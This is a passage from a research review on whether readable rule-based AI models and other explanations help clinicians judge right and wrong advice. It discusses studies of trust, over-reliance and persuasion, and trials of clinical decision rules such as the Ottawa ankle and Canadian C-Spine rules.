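Some physicians have objected to rules even though they found them easy to read. *An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a screen for a system that will recommend ventilator settings in intensive care. In a questionnaire, future users selected five of 17 kinds of explanation, including rules. The team then drew a more detailed mock-up, which showed the rule as an if-then sentence or a decision tree, and discussed it with four resident physicians. The rule was meant to approximate how the system reached its recommendation.

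Three of the four agreed that the rule was easy to understand, and the fourth didn't answer. All four said that it was unsuitable for everyday clinical work, and they asked the team to leave it out of the system. They gave three reasons:

- The rule would make the system look simpler than it is.
- Less experienced colleagues could learn rules from the screen that are incorrect or that nobody has clinically validated.
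- A note explaining that the rules are only an approximation would take up additional resources.

One physician called the problem "false security". Another wrote that the rule makes users feel they understand the model but represents it incompletely. The objections were strong enough that Jung and colleagues did not show the rules to the four nurses in their second session.

This is a small piece of evidence. The physicians all belonged to a research group involved in the project, they reached their view in a joint discussion, and they were looking at a mock-up that didn't involve a real patient. But the worry about false security is reasonable, because misleading rules won experts' trust in Lakkaraju and Bastani's bail experiment.

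The physicians were less strict about attributions, which also simplify the model. Most strongly agreed that a chart of the most important inputs suited their work, although one asked what consequences he should draw from it. Some of Röber and colleagues' interviewees were more suspicious. They found attributions quick and intuitive but wondered whether a complex decision could be that simple, and one called the chart almost "not believable".

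Nurses may want less explanation of any kind. The nurses in Jung and colleagues' study said even the chart of important inputs didn't suit their daily work, and they preferred a brief warning and a certainty score. In Brown and colleagues' study, physicians rated explanations as more important after working through the cases than before, while the nurses' average rating didn't change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses more often follow set protocols, which an explanation is unlikely to alter.

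### What clinicians say their trust depends on

Interviews suggest that the form of an explanation is only a small part of why clinicians trust a model. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, watched 16 HIV care staff use a prototype that shows the risk of treatment failure. The staff looked first for the values they already use, especially viral load and the count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell. Many also wanted the model to consider homelessness, money problems and family support. Several were willing to trust it gradually, for instance after using it alongside their normal practice.

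One participant said they would probably open the explanation only if the prediction conflicted with their own judgment. A model's own rules should be most useful in that situation.

Clinicians' trust also has sources that rules do less to support. Three of the eight clinicians who discussed trust with Röber and colleagues said trust comes automatically once a device has been tested, certified and approved, much as they trust laboratory equipment without knowing how it works. About half of the interviewees brought up, unprompted, the data behind the model or how its developers had validated it, and a rule contains neither. Five of the participants in Haas and colleagues' study stressed that trust takes a long time to build and depends on continued use.

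An explanation can also destroy trust. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), a study with clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics, clinicians became more confident when they could check the evidence behind a prediction, but their trust collapsed as soon as they saw an illogical weight for an input. This loss of trust may be justified if the rules are the model's own, because the absurd condition is part of the calculation. But if the rules were extracted from the model, the extraction may be at fault, and the clinician may be rejecting a good model.

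### Would a model's own rules do better?

The studies by Brown, Bergomi, Haas and their colleagues all used rules or trees extracted from opaque models, and the ventilator mock-up imitated such rules. Their results can't establish how clinicians would react to a classifier that computes its predictions from the rules it shows. Two other studies provide more relevant evidence.

Röber and colleagues showed their interviewees a model made of weighted rules, alongside SHAP scores and counterfactuals for an opaque model. The clinicians still tended to prefer the SHAP scores, which they could take in at a glance, though two said they already knew this kind of chart and might be biased towards it. But the clinicians also said that the rules resembled the way they make decisions, made the prediction more believable and gave them a sense of control, which they would value when the stakes were high.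 One thought that developers should always start with such a simple model and move to a complex one only if necessary. The example was small and invented, the interviews lasted half an hour, and nobody had to use the rules for a patient.

In the second study, *On the role of explanations in machine learning prediction of nonalcoholic steatohepatitis*, Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues (2025) used real patient data and trained models to detect an inflammatory form of fatty liver disease without a biopsy. They compared explanations from a single decision tree, which a person can read, with those from a random forest, which combines many trees and is too complex to read.

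Both explanations had the same layout, with a table of the patient's values, a SHAP chart and a short text. For the forest, the text listed the factors that raised or lowered the risk. For the tree, it also gave thresholds from the patient's path through the tree, such as "greater than 4% and less than 7%" for HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. The program merged repeated conditions and left out those with little influence according to SHAP. The practitioners therefore saw parts of the model's rule, but not enough to apply it themselves.

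Eleven medical practitioners rated whether the explanation made medical sense, increased trust, was easy to understand, helped them check the prediction and would influence their decisions about real patients. None of the five ratings differed significantly between the tree and the forest. Babakov and colleagues conclude that transparency doesn't make a model more acceptable, and recommend the forest, which was 75% accurate compared with 68% for the tree.

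That conclusion is too strong for the data. The practitioners gave only 10 ratings of the tree and 14 of the forest, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The shared table and SHAP chart also made the two explanations more alike. The researchers chose only cases that both models had classified correctly, because they feared that wrong predictions would lower the ratings. But thresholds may be most useful when a model is wrong, because they might help a doctor notice that it has treated a normal value as a danger sign.

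Many of the thresholds in the study's tree made little medical sense, including those for platelets and for ALT, a liver enzyme, but none of the participants asked about them. Babakov and colleagues suspect that the practitioners read only the names of the factors and whether each one raised or lowered the risk. Each person saw only a few cases, so they may not have seen the worst thresholds. But if doctors do read rules this way, they are using them as attributions and ignoring the thresholds, which only rules provide.

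In Bergomi and colleagues' study, clinicians rated the Bayesian network the least understandable and least helpful of three explanations, even though it was the only one that came from a model transparent by design. The two clinicians who thought aloud often skipped it. The researchers wonder whether their training video explained it well enough.

Earlier studies showed medical experts the rules of real classifiers. Pazzani's team compared rules with other rules, and Gennatas and colleagues asked clinicians how ill a group of patients was. Neither study offered the experts attributions as an alternative. No study seems to have directly compared, among clinicians, the complete rules of a working classifier with attributions for the same classifier.

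Until someone runs such a study, clinicians' reasons for disliking extracted rules are a better guide than their average ratings. Two of the ventilator physicians' objections would largely disappear if the system showed a model's own rules. Those rules would not make the system look simpler than it is, provided the screen also showed how the model combines them, and they would not need a note saying they are approximate. The other objection would remain, because a junior doctor could still mistake a learned association, such as the one between a long hospital stay and recurrence, for established medical knowledge.

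The heart specialists wanted the whole picture, but an anchor gave them only two conditions. They would probably complain of too much detail with the bladder cancer model, which could give them dozens of clauses for a single patient. Its developers would have to shorten the display, and each clause they hid would make the explanation more like the incomplete ones that the ventilator physicians objected to.

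A hospital with a rule-based classifier can show clinicians both rules and attributions, because SHAP also works on readable models, as the fatty liver study showed. Eight of the 15 participants in Haas and colleagues' study wanted a combination of explanations, as did 18 of the 39 in Brown and colleagues' study. One cardiologist proposed showing the SHAP chart first and letting users click for more detail. For a Tsetlin machine, the click could show the clauses that fired and their votes. Most clinicians might rarely open these details, but those who disagreed with a prediction could check the actual calculation instead of an approximation.

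## Do rules help clinicians accept right advice and reject wrong advice?

A clinician who opens the clauses because she disagrees with a prediction must then decide whether to change her mind. The rules help her only if they make her more likely to accept correct predictions and reject incorrect ones. They could instead make all the model's predictions more convincing, which researchers can easily mistake for help.

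Suppose a doctor chooses between two options with advice from a model that is right two times in three. If a new display makes her follow three more predictions than before, regardless of whether they are right, on average she gains two correct decisions and loses one. Her accuracy rises even though she has become no better at telling good advice from bad. If the model is always right, any display that makes her follow it more often will look like a success. An experiment therefore has to include wrong advice and report whether people followed it.

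### Choosing an antidepressant

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for hypothetical patients described in written cases. Each clinician worked through 17 cases, five without advice and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, with one wrong for every two right. They labelled each one as the output of a different model so that clinicians would not form a general opinion of the model's accuracy.

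The recommendations came with four displays:

- No explanation.
- A placebo, which stated only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes.
- A feature explanation, which highlighted four aspects of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the prediction.
- Heuristics, which were prescribing rules that two expert psychopharmacologists had put together, such as favouring a sedating drug for a patient with insomnia.

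The heuristics are therefore expert-written rules, not a model's own.

To score the choices, five senior psychopharmacologists rated 24 drugs for each patient as 0 (worst choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). Each clinician's choice received the rating that the experts gave that drug most often. Without advice, the average score was 0.357. The last column of the table weights the other two columns by the experiment's ratio of two right recommendations to one wrong one.

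| Display | Right advice | Wrong advice | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.394 | 0.298 | 0.362 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 | 0.342 |
| Features | 0.397 | 0.262 | 0.352 |
| Expert heuristics | 0.390 | 0.327 | 0.369 |

When the advice was wrong, clinicians scored 0.327 with heuristics (95% CI 0.277 to 0.376) and 0.262 with features (95% CI 0.214 to 0.310). Only the score with features was significantly below the 0.357 they achieved without advice. However, the scores with heuristics and with features did not differ significantly from each other, so these results don't establish that the heuristics protected clinicians from wrong advice. Each clinician saw only one wrong recommendation with each display, so the averages are imprecise.

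The evidence against feature explanations is weaker than it looks for the same reason. The score with feature explanations was not significantly below the 0.298 for wrong advice with no explanation, so the wrong advice itself may account for most of the low score.

If the heuristics did have a real advantage, that would still be weak evidence about learned rules. The heuristics included contraindications, which might have helped clinicians choose a better drug even without a recommendation on the screen.

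The clinicians also did not follow most of the right advice. Someone who always took the recommended drug would have scored 0.667, but clinicians with advice averaged 0.356, almost exactly what they scored alone. With right advice they averaged 0.384, which was not a significant improvement. Each right recommendation was worth a full point, so they can't have followed more than about 38% of them. The clinicians in Bergomi and colleagues' COVID-19 study agreed with 86% of predictions when half were wrong, so how much clinicians rely on a model evidently depends heavily on the task.

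Clinicians' reports of their confidence and of how helpful they found the advice did not match their choices well. They were about equally confident in their decisions whether they received right advice, wrong advice or none. Those who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those not at all familiar with it. Yet clinicians with more familiarity tended to rate the recommendations as more helpful.

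### Deciding on an insulin dose

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, tested rules that described the system's own thresholds, but with lay people. Participants imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and decided whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. A fictitious system advised them based on factors such as planned exercise, alcohol, sleep and temperature. One group saw only the advice. A second also saw a rule, for instance that the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 °C and would have advised a normal dose above 30 °C. A third saw similar past situations instead of a rule.

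The first experiment tested understanding. Forty-five people went through 18 practice cases and then 30 new ones, in which they had to predict the system's advice and name the factor that decided it. The people who had seen rules were significantly better at naming the factor but not significantly better at predicting the advice.

There are two plausible reasons. The situations may have been too intuitive, since people without any explanation named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, when guessing would have given 33%. Participants also said afterwards that they had trouble applying an explanation of one case to the next, and several wanted to know why a rule held, which can't be learned from a rule taken from data.

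In the second experiment, with 45 other people, the system was right only two-thirds of the time because some of its thresholds were wrong. For example, the correct dose was lower if the person planned more than 17 minutes of exercise, but the system applied this rule only above 20 minutes. During 18 practice cases, participants learned after each decision whether it was correct. This feedback should have helped the group with rules, because an attentive person could compare it with the thresholds and work out where the system went wrong.

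The group given rules and the group given examples both followed the advice more often than the group without explanations, but neither made significantly better decisions. Accuracy was slightly higher with both kinds of explanation, but people would also get a small rise by following the advice more often without judging whether it was right.

The finding about rules is fragile. The difference in how often people followed the advice was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). With only about 15 people in each group, that result depended on excluding one person in the rules group who had followed the advice only a third of the time. The evidence that examples persuaded people is much stronger (*p* < 0.001).

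### A familiar score and an unfamiliar AI

Clinicians already have a readable score for sore throats, the Modified Centor Score, which estimates the probability of strep throat from the patient's age, fever, swollen neck glands, pus on the tonsils and the absence of a cough. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) compared this score with a mock-up of an AI that diagnoses strep from a smartphone photo.

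The 121 participants were physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who treat patients remotely. Each diagnosed four cases with the Centor score and then four others with the AI. The AI's diagnosis came with either figures on the AI's accuracy, a bar chart of the features that counted for and against strep, or similar earlier cases.

| | Centor score | AI with accuracy figures | AI with feature chart | AI with similar cases |
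|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strep cases identified | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Agreement with the advice | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Stated trust (seven-point scale) | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Healthy patients sent for a strep test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |

("Healthy" here means only that the patient did not have strep.)

Clinicians agreed with the AI more than with the Centor score, but they trusted it less when it came with accuracy figures or a feature chart. Clinicians in those two groups also sent more patients without strep for a confirmatory test, so their lower trust affected their decisions. Measuring only agreement or only trust would have missed this.

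However, the study does not fairly compare a readable score with an opaque AI, because it displayed their results differently and always presented the Centor cases first. The AI displayed "positive" or "negative", while the Centor score displayed a probability, which was only 11% to 17% even for the patients who had strep. A clinician who read "15%" and answered "no strep" had understood the score, but the study counted her as disagreeing with it. The difference in display probably explains much of the gap in agreement and in the number of strep cases identified.

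Gomez and colleagues attribute clinicians' higher trust in the Centor score to its familiarity and to endorsements from bodies such as the American College of Physicians, so that trust does not show that clinicians trust things they can read. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025), the psychologists interviewed likewise found a model easier to interpret when its explanation used the format of scores they already used. A new Tsetlin machine would be neither familiar nor endorsed, even if its clauses were short.

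All the advice in the strep experiment was correct, so more agreement could only improve the diagnoses. Likewise, all the advice was correct in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022). Its 28 participants were health workers, including 20 nurses and five doctors. They read a patient's history, estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future, saw an AI's prediction and estimated again. Each participant did this for one patient with an explanation and for another without one.

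The explanation highlighted the past diagnoses that most affected the prediction. It also showed diagnoses the patient did not have but which would have changed the prediction. Together, these resemble a rule with some negated conditions, but Panigutti and colleagues class the method with feature attributions such as SHAP, and nobody saw an if-then statement.

The median participant moved 31% of the way towards the AI's answer when it came with an explanation, but didn't move when it came without one. At that rate, a nurse who first estimated a 40% chance of a heart attack would raise it to about 59% if the AI's answer was 100%. Participants reported practically the same trust in both versions. Many were dissatisfied with the explanation, and one doctor said that it made the decision "a lengthy and arduous process". An explanation can therefore change people's decisions without increasing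 their trust, even when they are dissatisfied with it.

Every patient in the study was about to have a heart attack, so moving towards the AI's prediction always meant moving towards the right answer. Nobody knows whether the explanation would have moved participants just as far towards a false alarm.

### A visible formula and a missed mistake

Four experiments in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) found that seeing how a model works can make people less able to notice when it has gone wrong, although helping people notice this is one of the main arguments for readable models. In the experiments, 3,800 lay people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum, not a set of rules, and the task wasn't medical. But the experiments are unusually good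 at isolating the effect of showing people how a model works, because everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied.

Some participants saw the model's formula, while others saw only the predicted price. The simplest version of the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Another version used eight inputs instead of two.

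People who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting the model's output for a new apartment. But for ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input model as a black box. Following them more closely would have improved their results, because the model was more accurate than they were.

The researchers then included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model badly overpriced it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, however unusual the combination. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, even though the formula showed the cause of the mistake.

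This happened in three of the four experiments. In the exception, participants had priced every apartment themselves before they heard about the model, and seeing the formula made no difference to how well they corrected it. In the last experiment, some participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared.

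A readable model did help the researchers find its mistakes. They chose the strange apartments by working out from the formula where it would fail, which they note would have been harder with a black box. They had time and were deliberately looking for mistakes. A team that checks a model before a hospital installs it is in the same position, but a doctor seeing a patient usually is not.

### The wider evidence on explanations

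Physicians say they want explanations. Diprose and colleagues (2020) surveyed 170 of them about a hypothetical machine-learning calculator for the risk of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. According to *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, 88% preferred an explainable system, and physicians' trust was strongly associated with explainability. But the survey didn't ask whether they would give up accuracy for an explanation. *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms* describes how the survey measured trust by what physicians said they would do with the calculator's output. The antidepressant and strep studies both found gaps between what clinicians said and what they did.

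Showing clinicians actual explanations has had mixed effects on their trust. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, screened 778 articles and found 10 that measured this effect. Explanations increased trust in five studies and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation. The reviewers judged all 10 studies to have at least a moderate risk of bias.

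In one of the reviewed studies, Naiseh and colleagues gave 41 physicians and pharmacists advice about prescribing chemotherapy. The participants were more inclined to accept the advice when it came with an explanation, but the explanations didn't help them identify wrong recommendations.

Studies of medical images look more favourable. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026) reviews studies of explanations and reports that 24 of 33 assessments found they increased trust or confidence, while 23 of 34 studies found better diagnostic decisions. But some of these gains may come from the AI's predictions rather than the explanations. For example, accuracy in a neurosurgical task rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included explanations, but the predictions alone might have raised it as much.

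Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, separated the effect of a model's estimate from the effect of an explanation. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation compared parts of the image with parts of images from the model's training data.

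The model's estimate reduced participants' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding the explanation reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further reduction was not statistically significant. The explanation also did not significantly change how much participants trusted the model or relied on it. They relied on it appropriately for 66% of images without the explanation and 69% with it, a difference that could also be due to chance.

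The averages hide large differences between participants. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with explanations than without them. Age and experience did not predict who would benefit. In this study, participants who said afterwards that the explanations had helped were more likely to have improved. These results are imprecise because the study had only 10 participants. But if clinicians vary this much, the average result of any small study will depend heavily on who takes part.

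The 2026 review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that clinicians perform substantially worse when the AI is wrong, one of its most robust findings. Explanations often increased trust in very accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, as they should, but clinicians often couldn't tell which individual recommendations were wrong. Recognizing the patient for whom a model fails is harder than learning that the model is generally good, and rules are supposed to help with that harder task.

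*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes an experiment in which clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. The review also links this experiment, along with two others, to over-reliance or related biases. Both findings can be true, because clinicians' overall score can improve while they accept more of the wrong advice.

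None of these experiments gave clinicians the complete rules of a classifier learned from patient data and then checked how the clinicians responded to its right and wrong predictions. Jacobs and colleagues tested clinicians but used rules from experts. Van der Waa and colleagues used the system's own thresholds but tested lay people on an invented system. Most of the other explanations were not rules. The evidence against rules is therefore as indirect as the evidence for them, and it is mainly useful for suggesting how rules could go wrong.

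### Persuasion

People may treat an explanation as an argument for the advice. This would explain why participants in the studies by van der Waa, Panigutti and their colleagues moved towards advice that came with reasons. Written explanations may be especially persuasive. In *Fool Me Once* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with an imperfect AI, using three types of explanation or none, and the written explanations led them to rely too much on the AI.

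However, giving a reason does not seem to persuade clinicians automatically. In the antidepressant experiment, the gap between clinicians' scores with right and wrong advice roughly measures how far the advice swayed them. This gap was about 0.05 with the placebo explanation and 0.10 with no explanation, so the placebo, if anything, made the advice less influential. The gap was largest with features, at 0.14, and was 0.06 with the expert heuristics.

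Medical knowledge may also offer some protection against plausible explanations. The trade publication DHInsights describes a dermatology study in which a language model's plausible explanations convinced people without medical training, but clinicians were much harder to persuade when an explanation conflicted with their own judgment. Van der Waa's lay participants may therefore have been easier to sway than doctors would be.

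But this protection works only if the wrong advice looks wrong, and a false rule can sound perfectly sensible.

### Overload and attention

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula distracted people from the apartment. Someone busy with prices per bathroom may not notice that three bathrooms is strange for a one-bedroom home. People shown the eight-input formula also performed worst on ordinary apartments, which fits this explanation.

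In the first two experiments, participants guessed the model's prediction before giving their own price. People who could see the formula guessed it well, so they had just written down an inflated figure. That figure, rather than the formula itself, may have influenced their price. The last experiment left out this step, and the formula still made people worse at correcting the price. The warning removed the difference, as expected if the problem was that people hadn't noticed the odd combination.

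"Overload" may be too strong a word, though, since the formula in that last experiment had only two inputs and was no longer than a typical clinical rule. Even a little information about the model may draw attention away from the case. If so, making the rules shorter would not fully solve the problem. A doctor could check that a patient meets both conditions of clause C149 (more than three tumours and over three days in hospital) and fail to ask whether the patient stayed that long only because nobody could drive him home.

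Clinicians can also respond to too much information by not reading it. In an earlier study by Naiseh and colleagues, which Rosenbacke and colleagues also reviewed, physicians and pharmacists skipped explanations that seemed redundant, complex or likely to delay the decision. Clinicians who skip a rule avoid being distracted by it, but they also can't use it to spot an error.

### Feeling that one understands

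In van der Waa and colleagues' first experiment, people who saw rules rated their understanding of the system significantly higher than people who saw no explanation. Rules also improved, on average, people's ability to name the factor that decided the system's advice. But people's ratings of their understanding had no relationship with how well they predicted the advice (*r* = −0.007) and no significant relationship with how well they named the deciding factor. The physicians who feared "false security" from rules on a ventilator screen had predicted something similar.

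Explanations can also raise clinicians' confidence in their own decisions. The 16 clinicians in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* became significantly more confident when they used the system, but their accuracy stayed about the same. In the gestational-age study, participants' confidence rose slightly when they saw explanations, but their errors did not fall significantly.

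It is less clear that such feelings cause over-reliance. In the first apartment experiment, people were about a quarter of a point more confident on a five-point scale in the simple visible formula than in the eight-input black box, but they followed the two equally closely. In the second experiment, even the difference in confidence was not significant.

Clinicians may also use an explanation to confirm what they already think. Some participants in Naiseh and colleagues' earlier study looked at explanations only for that purpose. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI* (2024) found that explanations raised clinicians' trust in an AI's skin cancer diagnoses by about 18%, but trust depended much more on whether the clinician agreed with the diagnosis. The average trust score was 7.6 when they agreed and 4.8 when they didn't. In the phase with explanations, the average was almost identical for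 diagnoses the AI made with high and low confidence (6.95 and 6.96).

This is surprising, because clinicians say they care about uncertainty. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, knowing the model's uncertainty drew more "strongly agree" answers than any other kind of information, although the difference was not statistically significant. If clinicians overlook a plain statement that the model is unsure, they could also overlook a suspicious threshold.

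### Learning to think like the model

A readable model can also change what people think before they see its prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this in a pilot study in which participants priced each apartment, saw the model's prediction and then revised their price. People who could see the two-input formula soon gave first estimates closer to the model's predictions. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the model's prices per bathroom and per square foot from earlier apartments and started using them in their own estimates.

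Learning a model's rule is useful if the rule is good, which is why clinicians learn the Ottawa ankle rules. But a doctor who has absorbed a model's rule can no longer check the model independently. She will agree with it on the next patient because both are using the same rule, and she may take the agreement as a sign that the prediction is right.

As a precaution, a clinician could record her own judgment before she sees the prediction or the rules, since participants in the apartment experiments who priced the apartments first were not misled by the formula. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest hiding the details of a model until the user asks for them, and warning the user when a case is unusual. They tested only the warning, by marking apartments they already knew were unusual. A hospital would need software that can recognize an unusual patient, including one whose individual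 values all look normal.

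## Have readable rules changed care and patient outcomes?

Most of the experiments so far tested only decisions about patients described on paper. Clinical decision rules have the longest record with real patients of any readable rules, and researchers have tested a few of them in trials to see whether they change care. In several of these trials, doctors ordered fewer X-rays or scans without missing more injuries. In at least one, the rule had no such effect, although it was just as readable.

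### How researchers make a clinical decision rule

The Canadian C-Spine Rule helps doctors decide which patients with a possible neck injury need imaging. *Evaluation of the safety of C-spine clearance by paramedics* describes how researchers derived it. Emergency doctors at ten Canadian hospitals recorded 20 findings for each of 8,924 patients before any X-ray. Where possible, a second doctor examined the patient independently. The researchers kept only findings that were associated with serious injury and on which the two doctors usually agreed (a kappa above 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A statistical procedure similar to a decision tree then split the patients into groups with more and fewer injuries, and the researchers turned the result into a short set of steps. They later tested the rule on 8,283 new patients, and it identified 99% of the important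 injuries.

An algorithm therefore helped produce the C-Spine Rule, as one helps produce the clauses of a Tsetlin machine. But the bladder cancer clauses came from data on 330 patients in one trial, and the team had not yet tested them on patients from elsewhere. A doctor can apply the whole C-Spine Rule from a pocket card, whereas clause C149 is one vote among at least 80.

The two kinds of rule also weigh errors differently. The C-Spine researchers wanted to miss no serious injuries and accepted many unnecessary X-rays to achieve this. In the original data, their rule caught all 151 serious injuries but cleared only 42.5% of the patients without one. The F1 score that Abbas and colleagues used to compare their models counts a missed recurrence and a false alarm equally. Doctors who have learned that a negative Ottawa or C-Spine result is very safe shouldn't assume the same of a learned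 clause that looks similar.

### Fewer ankle X-rays

Under the Ottawa ankle rules, a patient with pain around the ankle bones needs an ankle X-ray only if she couldn't put weight on the foot after the injury and still can't take four steps, or if either ankle bone is tender along its back edge or at its tip.

*Implementation of the Ottawa ankle rules* (1994) reports a trial with 2,342 adults at two hospitals. Ankle X-rays fell by 28% at the hospital that introduced the rules and rose by 2% at the other.

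A much larger study followed, covering 12,777 adults at eight Canadian hospitals. *Multicentre trial to introduce the Ottawa ankle rules for use of radiography* (Stiell, Wells and colleagues, 1995) compared a year before the hospitals introduced the rules with a year after. The teaching consisted of a one-hour lecture, handouts, pocket cards and two posters in each department. The share of patients sent for an ankle X-ray fell from 82.8% to 60.9%, and it fell at every hospital.

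Doctors filled in a form for 77% of the patients in the second year. According to those forms, they interpreted the ankle rule correctly 97% of the time and followed it 95% of the time. Patients without a fracture spent 54 minutes in the department if they had no X-ray and 87 minutes if they had one.

The researchers also phoned patients ten days later to look for missed fractures. They found seven among 1,301 patients who had gone home without an X-ray (0.5%) and three among 732 who had been X-rayed (0.4%). Doctors had applied the rules correctly in only one of the seven cases. All ten fractures healed without lasting effects. These results are reassuring about the rules, but the researchers had no figures on missed fractures from the year before, so they couldn't check whether the number had changed.

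The 1995 study had no control hospitals, so X-ray use could have fallen for reasons other than the rules. A randomised trial in Paris makes it less likely that such reasons explain the whole fall. According to Relias Media's *Implementation of the Ottawa Ankle Rules in France*, requests for X-rays fell by 22% among clinicians who had learned the rules and had a checklist on each patient's chart, but rose by 0.5% in the control group.

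Patients in these trials waited less and had one fewer X-ray, but their ankles were not expected to heal better. Helping patients with a model that predicts cancer recurrence is harder, because doctors must act on the prediction in a way that improves patients' health.

### One rule that worked and one that didn't

Two later trials come close to a natural experiment on readability, because the same research group tested two readable rules in the same 12 Canadian emergency departments at about the same time, with nearly identical methods. In each trial, the researchers paired hospitals by how often they ordered imaging and randomly chose one from each pair to introduce the rule. Doctors at the chosen hospitals agreed to a policy of following the rule, attended a one-hour teaching session and received pocket cards. Before ordering imaging, they had to tick the rule's criteria on the request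 form or give a reason for overriding it.

*Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues, 2009) reports the neck trial. *A prospective cluster-randomized trial to implement the Canadian CT Head Rule* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues, 2010) reports the other trial, which tested a rule for minor head injuries. The rule recommends a CT scan if any one of seven criteria holds, such as age over 65 or more than two episodes of vomiting.

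| | C-Spine Rule | CT Head Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 11,824 | 4,531 |
| Imaging rate, hospitals with the rule | 61.7% → 53.3% | 62.8% → 76.2% |
| Imaging rate, control hospitals | 52.8% → 58.9% | 67.5% → 74.1% |
| Doctors interpreted the rule correctly | 82.9% | 82.5% |
| Imaging ordered despite a negative rule | 40 cases (1,672 forms) | 141 cases (909 forms) |
| Important injuries missed | 0 | 0 |

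The neck rule reduced imaging. The hospitals that introduced it started with an imaging rate about nine percentage points above that of the control hospitals, so part of the change could be both groups drifting back towards the average. But their rate then fell below the control rate, and the gap widened in the following year, after the researchers had withdrawn the training and reminders. That year the rate was 53.1% at the hospitals using the rule and 61.7% at the controls.

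The head rule didn't reduce scanning. Scans increased at all six hospitals that introduced it, and the increase did not differ significantly from the change at the control hospitals (*p* = 0.16).

Doctors interpreted the two rules almost equally well, so a difference in understanding is unlikely to explain the opposite results. Both figures come only from forms for patients whom doctors had already decided to scan, so they may not apply to all patients. But doctors scanned against the head rule's advice far more often than against the other rule's.

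The conditions around the head rule were worse. An earlier study had suggested that doctors could safely reduce the scanning rate to 62.4%, and the intervention hospitals were already at 62.8% when the trial began. CT scanners had also become much easier to access. In interviews after the trial, doctors said that in a crowded department, a quick scan seemed to get a patient home faster than a careful examination. Some thought even trivial injuries on a scan should be documented, and many felt they could get around the rule without consequences. Before the trial, clinicians had also worried that they would forget the rule and that patients and families would expect a scan.

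A clearer display would help doctors remember a rule but would solve hardly any of the other problems. A second randomised trial tested whether doctors' habits would change if reminders about the head rule were combined with feedback on their performance and a quality improvement programme. According to *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians’ use of five validated imaging decision rules*, this didn't reduce scanning either. The scanning rate went from 41.5% to 39.8% with the programme and from 42.9% to 42.7% without it.

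The PECARN rules, named after the Pediatric Emergency Care Applied Research Network, identify children with head injuries who are at very low risk of an important brain injury. In a trial at 13 emergency departments between 2011 and 2014, doctors at some departments used software that displayed the child's risk and a recommendation about CT. At those departments, the odds of a scan fell by about a quarter among children who were not at very low risk (adjusted odds ratio 0.73, 95% CI 0.60 to 0.88), with no such fall at the control sites. Doctors diagnosed all 37 important injuries at the first visit before they had the software, and 32 of 33 afterwards. The researchers did not assign departments at random, so this is weaker evidence than the neck trial.

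These rules are also unusually successful. Stiell and colleagues note in both of the later trials that most decision rules never come into use because they aren't properly tested. Being readable is not enough reason to trust a new rule-based classifier as much as the Ottawa rules.

### What doctors remember and what they do

Doctors' reports about their use of a rule may not match what they do, so Brehaut, Wigton and colleagues (2006), in *Does a Clinical Decision Rule Guide Physician Decision-Making*, tested whether doctors' decisions follow the Ottawa rules. They sent 20 vignettes about ankle injuries to 240 Canadian emergency physicians, and 116 replied. Each vignette combined eight findings. Two belonged to the rules, three others predict a fracture but aren't in the rules, and three don't predict one. The physicians estimated how likely they were to order an X-ray in each case, and the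 researchers calculated how much weight each physician gave each finding.

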